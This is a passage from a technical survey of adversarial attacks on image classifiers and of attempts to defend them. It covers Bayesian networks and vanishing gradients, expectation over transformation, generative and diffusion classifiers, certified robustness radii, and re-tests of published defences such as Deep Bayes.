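Bortolussi and colleagues tested the prediction on a small regression problem in the plane, with all the data on the line x₁ = x₂. They sampled Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method whose draws approach the true posterior. With 512 neurons, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on how much noise the model assumed in the data, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. Gradients along the line were above 1 in every case, because the function itself changes in that direction.

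The experiment also shows the limits of this protection. The perpendicular gradients of the sampled functions vary even on the line, so individual networks still have slopes that an attacker could use. Away from the line, the average was no longer zero, and it was larger when the assumed noise was lower.

Carbone and colleagues averaged gradients over increasing numbers of sampled networks on 1,000 MNIST test pictures, and the averages had settled close to zero by about 100 networks. But *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found another cause of small gradients in the published code. Very large output scores had caused numerical overflow, which made the gradient zero for a large share of the pictures. Feng, Rudner and colleagues do not dispute the theory, but their corrected attacks broke the networks. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to tell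 how close a given network is to the ideal case.

Even with perfect sampling, the averaged gradient is not exactly zero, because a real classifier averages a finite number of networks. If their gradients are independent with mean zero, averaging 100 of them shrinks the typical gradient by a factor of √100, or 10. In the earlier linear example, an FGSM step of 0.1 would then shift the output by about 0.78 instead of about 7.8. But FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, and Carbone and colleagues note that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still produce an effective attack. The sign is meaningful if the classifier keeps using the same 100 networks, but mostly random if it draws new ones for each prediction.

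Not every collection of networks has the cancelling property, either. The bootstrap, an alternative that takes less computation, trains each network on a different random resample of the data. Carbone and colleagues expect it to fail because the resamples differ along M, while the cancellation requires variety in the directions perpendicular to M.

### A zero gradient and a wrong answer

Carbone and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any gradient-based attack is ineffective in the limit. This holds for an attack that starts exactly at an image on M, where the average gradient is zero. However, PGD starts at a random point that is almost certain to lie off M, where the theorem does not apply.

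Two equally likely networks are enough to show the problem. Suppose there are two classes, and let u be the size of a change perpendicular to M. The networks give the true class the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities)

z₁ = 4 + 10u − 20u²
z₂ = 4 − 10u − 20u²

and a logit z corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At u = 0 both networks give the true class a probability of 98.2%. Their loss gradients are −0.18 and +0.18, which average to zero.

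| Size of the change, u | Average loss gradient | Mean probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 49.2% |
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.1% |

The average loss has a minimum at u = 0, so FGSM from the original picture does not move. PGD from a random start at u = 0.1 keeps stepping outwards, because the gradient is positive from there to u = 1. The averaged prediction becomes wrong at about u = 0.45. By symmetry, a start at u = −0.1 leads to the same result in the other direction.

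This is a mild form of gradient masking, because a random start is enough to get past it.

More generally, the loss near a picture is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A zero gradient removes the middle term and leaves the last one untouched. In the example the second derivative at u = 0 is about 2.5, and roughly 70% of it comes from the steep slopes of ±10 that cancel in the first-order average. The steeper the cancelling slopes, the faster the average loss rises once the attacker moves away.

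A guarantee would need information about the whole set of allowed inputs. For example, if the gradient of the average loss had length at most G everywhere within l2 distance ε of an image, no allowed change could raise that loss by more than G · ε. The vanishing-gradient theorem shows that this gradient is zero on M but does not bound it elsewhere. The theorem also does not restrict gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, and Bortolussi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the protection extends to them.

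### Averaging losses and averaging predictions

A second problem arises once an attack has left M. The classifier averages probabilities and then chooses a class, so an attacker should aim at the averaged prediction. The FGSM formula above averages the gradients of the separate losses instead. If pᵢ is the probability that network i assigns to the true class, the two objectives and their gradients are:

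| What the attacker tries to raise | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of the average prediction | −log( (1/n) Σ pᵢ ) | −Σ ∇pᵢ / Σ pᵢ |
| The average of the losses | −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ | −(1/n) Σ (∇pᵢ / pᵢ) |

The second gradient divides each network's contribution by its pᵢ. A network that is already fooled has a very small pᵢ, so it gets the most weight, although the attacker can gain almost nothing more from it.

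The two gradients can even point in opposite directions. Suppose there are again only two classes, and three networks give the true class probabilities of 90%, 90% and 1%. The mean is 60.3%, so the combined answer is correct. A change u lowers the logit by u in the first two networks and raises it by u in the third. The gradient of the loss of the average prediction is +0.09, so the attacker should increase u. The average gradient of the losses is −0.26, almost entirely because of the third network, so an attacker who followed it would decrease u.

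| Change | First two networks | Third network | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 60.3% |
| u = +2 | 54.9% | 6.9% | 38.9% |
| u = −2 | 98.5% | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Increasing u fools the classifier, but decreasing it makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, even though the average loss goes up. A defence tested with the second objective can therefore look stronger than it is.

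Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction. They found that the published experiments on vanishing gradients had averaged the gradients of the losses instead. This does not affect the theorem, because all the networks agree on M, and when every pᵢ is the same, both gradients are zero. The gradients differ only where the networks disagree, which is where a successful attack takes place.

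### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to attack a classifier with random components is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe in general form. Researchers first proposed it for situations in which a random transformation alters a picture before it reaches the classifier. If f_r(x) is the prediction with random draw r, then

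∇ₓ E[ f_r(x) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

The attacker takes n draws, averages the gradients and uses the result in an ordinary attack such as PGD. For a Bayesian network, each draw is a set of weights. Averaging the gradients of the predicted probabilities and dividing by the mean probability gives the loss gradient for the average prediction.

EOT handles the randomness, but the attacker must still choose a suitable objective. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if its logits change in an unusual way. Its designers had attacked it with PGD and EOT, with little success, and claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of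 an ordinary picture from another class, and applied EOT to that objective. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

### How averaging helps the attacker

Averaging can also reveal a direction that individual gradients do not show. The clearest case is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to make gradients useless. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. Between jumps the loss is roughly constant, and a gradient describes only the small flat region around the picture. Tramèr and colleagues tested the version with the best reported results, which keeps a tenth of the values.

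The designers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first increased the number of PGD steps from 40 to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then ran an attack of 100 steps, each time estimating the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random perturbations whose standard deviation equalled the perturbation limit. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

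The average works because it describes how the loss changes over a region about as wide as the attacker's perturbation limit, where individual jumps matter much less. The result for the second network is especially bad for the defence because adversarial training alone provides substantial robustness at this perturbation limit, and adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that training against an attack that cannot reliably find adversarial examples does not make the network resistant to stronger attacks.

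Averaging has opposite effects in the theorem and in this attack because it preserves what the samples have in common. On M, networks drawn from an ideal posterior have no shared perpendicular slope, so the average is zero. With k-Winners-Take-All, the local gradients around a picture are erratic, but the loss still has an overall slope, which averaging preserves. The two-network example shows both effects, since the gradients have no common direction at u = 0 but a clear one at u = 0.1.

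Similar attacks have worked on other randomised defences. Adv-BNN, for example, combines a Bayesian neural network with adversarial training. Feng and colleagues cite a re-examination in which its robustness dropped significantly once the attacker averaged gradients.

### The attribution method called "expected gradients"

A method for explaining predictions has almost the same name. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use "expected gradients" for a way of scoring how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. For pixel i of a picture x, the score is

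φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

The average runs over reference pictures x′ from the data set and over positions α, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, on the straight line from x′ to x. The method uses one network, f, and takes the gradient of its output, not its loss. The scores for a picture add up to the difference between its output and the average output over the references, so nothing in the method makes the gradients cancel in the average. For the model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, an input of (1, 1) and references that average (0.5, 0.2), the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. They add up to 3.4, the difference between the output of 5 for the input and the average output of 1.6 for the references.

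Erion and colleagues also use the scores during training. They add a penalty to the loss,

L(θ) + λ Ω(φ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For images, Ω is the sum of the absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, so the network learns to spread importance smoothly across a picture. Calculating the scores exactly would be slow, but a single random reference per picture is enough at each training step.

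On CIFAR-10, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under the strongest random noise but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept accuracy on unaltered pictures at 92.5%, but the gain under noise was modest, and penalising differences between ordinary gradients worked about as well. All of these tests added random Gaussian noise rather than searching for the worst change to each picture.

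Even in the linear example with 784 pixels, the FGSM step of 0.1 shifts the output 28 times as far as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically does. The noise shifts it by only about 0.28 because most of the pixels' effects cancel.

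## Mathematical arguments for classifying with a generative model

The vanishing-gradient theorem applies to a Bayesian network only at real pictures, and an attacker can move away from them. Generative classifiers should help there, because a picture unlike any real cat should have a very low probability under "cat". This argument depends on where adversarial examples lie and on how accurately a trained model estimates p(x|y).

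### The off-manifold argument

Training shapes a discriminative network's outputs on the data manifold but has little influence elsewhere. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found unrecognisable images that both an ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified as a "1" with more than 90% probability. According to the off-manifold argument, adversarial examples exploit the same weakness because they lie just off the manifold, where the network's outputs are largely arbitrary.

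As Li and colleagues explain, an image's probability under a class is closely related to its distance from that class's part of the manifold. A slightly altered cat image is still much nearer to the cat images than to the dog images. To fool a generative classifier, an attacker would have to make the image more probable under the dog class than under the cat class, which should take a visible change.

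The same reasoning suggests a way to detect attacks. If a classifier labels a cat picture "dog", either the picture is ambiguous or log p(x, dog) is unusually low under a perfect model. Li and colleagues therefore reject a picture when −log p(x) exceeds its average over the training pictures by a chosen number of standard deviations. A second test applies the same rule to −log p(x, y), where y is the predicted class.

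The evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold is mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that regular adversarial examples almost always lie off it, but also constructs some on a learned approximation of the manifold, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten character. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to that paper the view that these on-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) concludes that the off-manifold account cannot be the full explanation. Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so such comparisons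 depend on the model used to approximate it.

Defences built on this idea also have a poor record, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes. Many of them used a generative model to move a picture back towards the manifold and then passed it to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues point out that this classifier is as vulnerable as before. Their own method and that of Li and colleagues do not use an ordinary classifier.

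### Adversarial spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem of the unknown manifold by using an artificial data set called adversarial spheres, in which the data manifold is two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which one.

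Their attack is PGD, except that it rescales the point to its original length after every step, which keeps the point on its sphere and so preserves its true class. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average l2 distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

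Gilmer and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises it to about 0.23. In a high-dimensional space, even a tiny region of errors is close to almost everything.

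A simpler network shows how errors can be both rare and close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of them lay outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point mixes all the coefficients, and their average was about right. An attacker instead moves towards an axis with a wrong coefficient. When the training data were unlimited, every coefficient came out right and the adversarial examples disappeared.

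The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. They are weaker evidence about generative classifiers, because Gilmer and colleagues tested only discriminative networks. A generative model that described each class as a thin shell would compare a point's length with 1 and 1.3, and moving the point along its sphere does not change that length. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, add that an attack can leave the true likelihood unchanged but reach a point where the model assigns a low likelihood to every class. A detector would then reject that point.

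### How three classifiers compute class scores

**Deep Bayes.** Li and colleagues gave this name to classifiers that model the picture x, the label y and the hidden variables z together. They compared seven ways to factorise the joint distribution p(x, z, y), including:

- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y), in which the picture depends on both the hidden variables and the label;
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z), in which the picture depends on the hidden variables alone;
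- DBX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z), a discriminative model in which the label depends on a code computed from the picture.

All of them train with a variational bound. To classify a picture, the program takes each class c in turn, draws K codes z₁, …, z_K from the encoder q(z|x, c), and computes

score(c) = log [ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, c) / q(zₖ|x, c) ]

Li and colleagues used importance sampling with K = 10 sampled codes. Dividing by q corrects for codes that the encoder proposes too often or too rarely. If two codes give ratios of 0.001 and 0.009, the variational bound would average their logarithms to get log 0.003, while importance sampling takes the logarithm of their average, log 0.005. On average, the importance-sampling estimate does not exceed the true log-probability, but it gets closer as K grows.

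In DBX, the factor p(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when scores are converted to probabilities. The label therefore doesn't depend on whether the image resembles real ones. In GFZ and GBZ, the term for how well a code reproduces the image stays inside the sum over codes, so codes that reproduce it badly have little influence on the label.

**Analysis by synthesis (ABS).** The Deep Bayes encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker may be able to mislead. Schott and colleagues use the encoder only during training. They train one variational autoencoder per digit, on pictures of that digit alone. For a test picture, the program tries 8,000 random codes in each autoencoder and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. If G_y(z) is the picture that class y's decoder produces from code z, the class score is, up to a constant,

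max over z of [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

where σ is the assumed pixel noise and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. The class that can best redraw the picture wins. Schott and colleagues also add a small constant to every class's likelihood, so that a picture no class can redraw gets roughly equal probabilities for all digits.

**The diffusion classifier.** Chen and colleagues start from a diffusion model that takes the class as an extra input. They add noise ε to the picture at many strengths t, which gives noisy pictures x_t, and measure how well the model predicts the noise for each class:

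score(y) = −E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the model's prediction and w_t is a weight for each noise strength. If the weighted error is 5.0 under "cat" and 6.1 under "dog", the difference of 1.1 gives "cat" a probability of 75%.

Chen and colleagues prove that these probabilities are exact if the gap between the log-likelihood and the variational bound is zero for every class. Equal gaps would also suffice, because they cancel. In practice, the classifier uses a score that differs from the bound. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared several sets of weights for the score. They found that the weights that make it a true variational bound performed worst and the weights from the diffusion model's training performed best. The score therefore succeeds only partly because it estimates log p(x|y).

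### A guarantee from distances

Schott and colleagues derive a guarantee for ABS from the squared distance in its score. Suppose a picture is at distance 2 from the best reconstruction by its own class and at distance 6 from the best one by any rival. Assume equal noise and equal priors for all classes, and ignore the penalty on codes. An l2 change of size ε can increase the first distance to at most 2 + ε and reduce the second to at least 6 − ε. The label is therefore safe as long as

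2 + ε < 6 − ε

which means that no change smaller than 2 can flip it. In general, the safe radius is half the difference between the two distances.

The guarantee is exact when the two reconstructions and the picture lie on a straight line. For example, if the correct reconstruction is at 0, the picture at 2 and the rival at 8, a change of 2 moves the picture to 4, halfway between the two reconstructions. In most other cases the true safe radius is larger, because a single change cannot move directly away from one reconstruction and directly towards the other, and because the correct class may have another code that fits the changed picture better.

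The penalty on codes can reduce the radius. If the noise variance σ² is 1 and the correct class's code has a penalty 4 higher than the smallest possible, the two scores become equal at a change of 1.5 instead of 2.

For the MNIST test set, Schott and colleagues report an average guaranteed l2 radius of 0.690, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with similar accuracy. Spread equally over all 784 pixels, a change of 0.690 is about 0.025 per pixel, or six of the 255 brightness steps. For l-infinity changes, the median guarantee was 0.06, a fifth of the usual MNIST limit. Attacks on ABS needed l2 changes much larger than the guaranteed radius to succeed.

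The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the best reconstruction for every rival class. If the search finds a distance of 6 when the true minimum is 4, the safe radius in the example is 1, not 2. Schott and colleagues consider their search reliable because the codes have only eight dimensions and the program tries many starting points, but they do not prove that it always succeeds.

The distance argument holds even if the generative model is inaccurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the closest training picture, has a guarantee of the same form. An accurate generative model helps because it can place a new picture close to its own class and far from the others, which makes the radius large.

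Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, instead guarantee a minimum likelihood under l-infinity changes. They follow the smallest and largest possible value of each number through the autoencoder. If a pixel may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network multiplies it by −2, the result lies between −1.2 and −0.8. Continuing in this way gives a number B(x) such that, for every allowed change δ,

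B(x) ≤ ELBO(x + δ) ≤ log p(x + δ)

Condessa and Kolter train the autoencoder to make B(x) large, so that no allowed change can make a genuine picture look very improbable. This does not protect the label, because an attacker could still raise the score of another class. A classifier would also need an upper limit on that score, but Condessa and Kolter leave attacks that raise likelihood to future work.

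### Certified radii for diffusion classifiers

The diffusion classifier averages over Gaussian noise, and two nearby pictures produce almost the same range of noisy pictures. In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the class probabilities cannot change by more than a fixed amount L per unit of l2 distance. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the label is safe for all changes smaller than

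(p_A − p_B) / (2L)

Even when p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, this radius is only about 0.39, less than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. The average radius over test pictures was 0.0002. Giving no weight to noise levels of 0.5 or below raised the average to 0.156, but Chen and colleagues caution that this may make the classifier less robust in practice, because it works from noisier pictures.

They obtained larger radii with randomised smoothing. This method adds noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If p_A and p_B are now the shares of votes for the top two classes, no l2 change smaller than

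R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The program estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty.

The original diffusion classifier estimates the likelihood of clean pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore derived variational bounds for pictures that already contain noise, and called the results noised diffusion classifiers. They compared their best version with DensePure, an earlier method that removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier:

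| l2 radius | Noised diffusion classifier: certified accuracy | DensePure: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

The results for the noised diffusion classifier come from 512 CIFAR-10 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, so the generative model contributes only by classifying noisy images more accurately. That advantage almost disappears at a radius of 1.0. The certificates apply to the smoothed variants, not to the original diffusion classifier, and they guarantee little under the usual l-infinity limit, which allows l2 changes of up to 1.74.

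### The "optimal" diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues also calculated how an ideal diffusion model would classify. They define it as the model with the smallest possible noise-prediction error on a given set of labelled pictures. For a finite set, a formula gives the best prediction. For each picture x⁽ⁱ⁾ of class y, it computes the probability sᵢ that the noisy picture came from x⁽ⁱ⁾, and then averages the noise that each of these origins would imply. The score for class y becomes

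−E[ (α_t/σ_t²) ‖ Σ sᵢ (x − x⁽ⁱ⁾) ‖² ]

where α_t/σ_t² is the ratio of signal to noise. Low noise levels count most, and at those levels nearly all the probability belongs to the nearest picture. The ideal model is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the ideal model had 100% robust accuracy at both the l-infinity limit of 8/255 and the l2 limit of 0.5. The trained diffusion classifier had 35.94% and 76.95%, respectively. Chen and colleagues take the perfect score as evidence that accurate density estimates make a classifier robust.

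However, the set behind the ideal model contains the test pictures and their correct labels, so each test picture starts at distance zero from its own class. By the same distance argument as for ABS, a nearest-neighbour classifier is safe against any l2 change smaller than half the distance to the nearest picture of another class. For the l-infinity limit, a distance of about 3.5 (twice 1.74) is enough. If the pictures are that far apart, the ideal model gets a perfect score because its set includes the test pictures and their labels, and it would also reach 100% robust accuracy if those labels were assigned at random.

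A fairer ideal model would use only the training pictures, and it could be a poor classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the adversarial spheres. Random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a new point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from the outer training points but about 1.64 from the inner ones, and it usually gets the wrong label even without an attack.

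Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained model may score lower because its estimate of p(x|y) is inaccurate or because its variational bound is far below the likelihood. They found that its noise-prediction error on adversarial examples was much larger than the ideal model's. Either cause could explain this, and they did not separate the two. Part of the difference must also come from the ideal model's access to the original image from which each adversarial example was made.

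Some evidence suggests that a loose bound is not the main problem. SBGC, a classifier that calculates the likelihood by integration instead of using the bound, had 0% robust accuracy in the same study, although it uses a different network. Chen and colleagues address both causes by first moving the picture towards higher likelihood, by up to 8/255 per value. This raised robust accuracy under l-infinity attack to 75.67% in their tests.

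### A nearly perfect model that fails

Better density estimates do not guarantee robustness. Fetaya and colleagues prove that a generative model can be as close as desired to the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, and still be easy to fool.

Their construction uses two classes and a high-dimensional space. The following example has 500 dimensions and lets the attacker move a point by 0.1:

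| Region, by distance from the centre | True share of class 0 | Model's share of class 0 | Share of class 1, true and in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.01% | almost 0% | 0.000001% |
| 1 to 1.1 | 99.99% | almost 100% | 0% |
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 0% | almost 100% |

The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, its only error is spreading the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. Since 1.1⁵⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10²⁰, the inner ball has almost none of that volume, so the model underestimates how often class 0 occurs there. Both divergences are below 0.005, and the model misclassifies about one random point in 20,000.

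An attacker can move a typical point of class 0, which lies in the shell between radii 1 and 1.1, into the inner ball by shifting it at most 0.1. Class 0 is truly 10,000 times as probable as class 1 there, so the correct label has not changed, but the model assigns class 1 about five trillion times the probability of class 0. The attack works on nearly every point of class 0, and class 0 makes up half the data. A detector that rejects inputs with low likelihood under the model does not help, because the attack raises that likelihood.

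The divergence is an average over the data, so errors in a region where random points almost never fall barely affect it. As with the adversarial spheres, that region can still be close to most of the data. The result rules out a general guarantee based on average accuracy, but it does not show that every generative classifier is vulnerable. The ABS guarantee is compatible with this result because the guarantee relies on distances for each picture, not on the model's overall quality. Fetaya and colleagues note that their example depends on the geometry of the data, and nobody has shown that photographs have this geometry.

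### What likelihood training rewards

Fetaya and colleagues also identify a practical obstacle. The usual training loss for a generative classifier has two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

If a model ignores the label and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, the second term is log 10, or about 3.3 bits. The first term is more than 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 picture, at roughly 3.5 bits for each of its 3,072 values. Training can therefore reduce the loss far more by modelling textures and backgrounds better than by learning the classes.

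Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fits this account. Fetaya and colleagues reached 56.8% with flow models, a type of generative model that computes the likelihood exactly. Adding an explicit classification loss raised this to 83.2%. Schott and colleagues reached 54% with ABS in a preliminary experiment, and Li and colleagues report less than 50% for GFZ. The diffusion classifier later reached 93.55%, so the obstacle is not absolute. But its weights differ from those of the true likelihood bound, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better density estimates.

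The label's small contribution to the log-likelihood also weakens the detection argument. To give the correct class among ten a probability of 99.999%, a model only needs to assign it a log-likelihood about 14 higher than each of the others. Log-likelihoods of whole pictures are in the thousands and vary between pictures by far more than 14. A cat picture with the label "dog" therefore does not have an unusually low likelihood, even under a model that classifies it as a cat with high confidence.

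Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes pixel by pixel. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the detection threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, every blend of every pair stayed above the threshold, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than real images. A gradient-free attack that moves between classes accordingly evaded both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10, but never on MNIST. Flow models compute exact likelihoods, so a loose variational bound cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results.

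They suspected that the difference depends on how much of a picture can be predicted from its label. Most of a digit's pixels are predictable once we know it is a 1, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat still leaves the cat's pose, position and background unknown. To test this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. The classifier still reached 98% accuracy, but the likelihood no longer dropped between classes, which matched the result on CIFAR-10.

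## Attack tests of variational and Bayesian classifiers, as first reported and as repeated

The proofs and guarantees above cover idealised or very small changes, so most of the evidence about trained classifiers comes from attacking them. A defence's designers usually publish the first tests, and other researchers sometimes repeat them with stronger attacks. Anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring the change and running the classifier on the altered picture, so a successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search found no adversarial example.

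A refutation applies to the networks that the researchers attacked, and other classifiers built on the same idea may do better. A re-test is directly comparable with the original only if both used the same limit, and one of the best-known re-tests of Bayesian networks used a different one. Classifiers that draw random numbers are also harder to test, since the same altered picture may fool them on one run and fail on the next.

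### Deep Bayes: the designers' tests

Li and colleagues tested their Deep Bayes classifiers on MNIST, where all were about 98% accurate on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, two fully generative versions, GFZ and GFY, classified fewer than half of the unaltered pictures correctly. A much deeper generative model of another type reached only 72.4%.

They therefore used two substitutes. The first, CIFAR-binary, contains only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Generative classifiers were about 90% accurate on it, compared with 97% for a Bayesian network. The attacks used only the 1,577 pictures that every model had classified correctly. The second substitute covered all ten classes. They passed each picture through part of VGG16, an ordinary pretrained network, and trained the generative classifier on the resulting features. This raised accuracy to about 90%, but it put an ordinary network between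 the picture and the generative classifier.

The attacks included FGSM, PGD, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and SPSA. MIM repeats FGSM and carries part of each step over into the next. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's output scores. The table gives accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-binary. In GFY and GBY, the distribution of the hidden variables depends on the class.

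| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-binary, PGD | CIFAR-binary, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |

PGD had thus already defeated most of these classifiers at the usual MNIST limit, and MIM reduced even GBZ to about 5% accuracy. Li and colleagues claimed only that generative classifiers were generally more robust than discriminative ones and that fooling them took larger, more visible changes, not that they could resist every possible attack. Under an l2 attack, for instance, many altered digits were ambiguous even to a person, such as a 4 that now resembled a 9.

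They also looked for gradient masking and considered it unlikely, because SPSA and attacks crafted on substitute networks did less damage than PGD. But this check can miss weaknesses in the defence, because SPSA estimates the slope of the same score that PGD follows. If that score is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples, both attacks can fail together.

### Deep Bayes: the detectors

Li and colleagues used a third detector besides the two likelihood tests described earlier. It compares the classifier's probabilities for a picture with the average probabilities for training pictures of the predicted class, and rejects the picture if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large. They set each detector to reject 5% of unaltered training pictures.

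On MNIST, the likelihood tests caught attacks with a limit of 0.3 or more, when the distortion was already obvious. On CIFAR-binary, they failed to catch attacks with a limit of 0.1, although the changes were visible and usually fooled the classifier.

In these tests the attacker did not know about the detector. Li and colleagues therefore also designed an adaptive attack that accounts for the random codes and adds a penalty for being detected. The table shows its results against GBZ and the likelihood test that uses the predicted class, on MNIST with a limit of 0.2. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

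| Weight on avoiding detection | Accuracy of GBZ | Successful attacks that the detector caught | Digits that got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

As the weight rises, the attack avoids the detector more often but fools the classifier less often. The paper concluded that an attacker could not defeat both at once. But at the attack's best setting, 22% of digits fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, and a better attack might avoid this trade-off.

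### Deep Bayes: the re-test

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested GBZ, the most robust version, using the designers' code and trained models. They noticed a warning sign in the original results, where PGD had not reduced accuracy to zero even at a limit of 0.5 on MNIST or 25/255 on CIFAR-10. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can get much more than a tenth of the digits right. An attack that leaves accuracy higher than that has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

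For each class k, GBZ draws a code z, uses it to reconstruct the picture as x* and to predict a label y*, and computes

score = −‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, k) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, k)

The first term is the reconstruction error. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the predicted label y* does not match class k. The last two terms compare the code's probability under the prior with its probability under the encoder. The classifier then combines the scores from ten codes per class.

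More PGD steps and more random codes made little difference. But when Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations per digit, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%, mainly because the classifier's estimate from ten codes is noisy. It gets even an unaltered digit wrong on 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could submit the same unaltered digit repeatedly. With a 10% chance of error per run, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one mistake.

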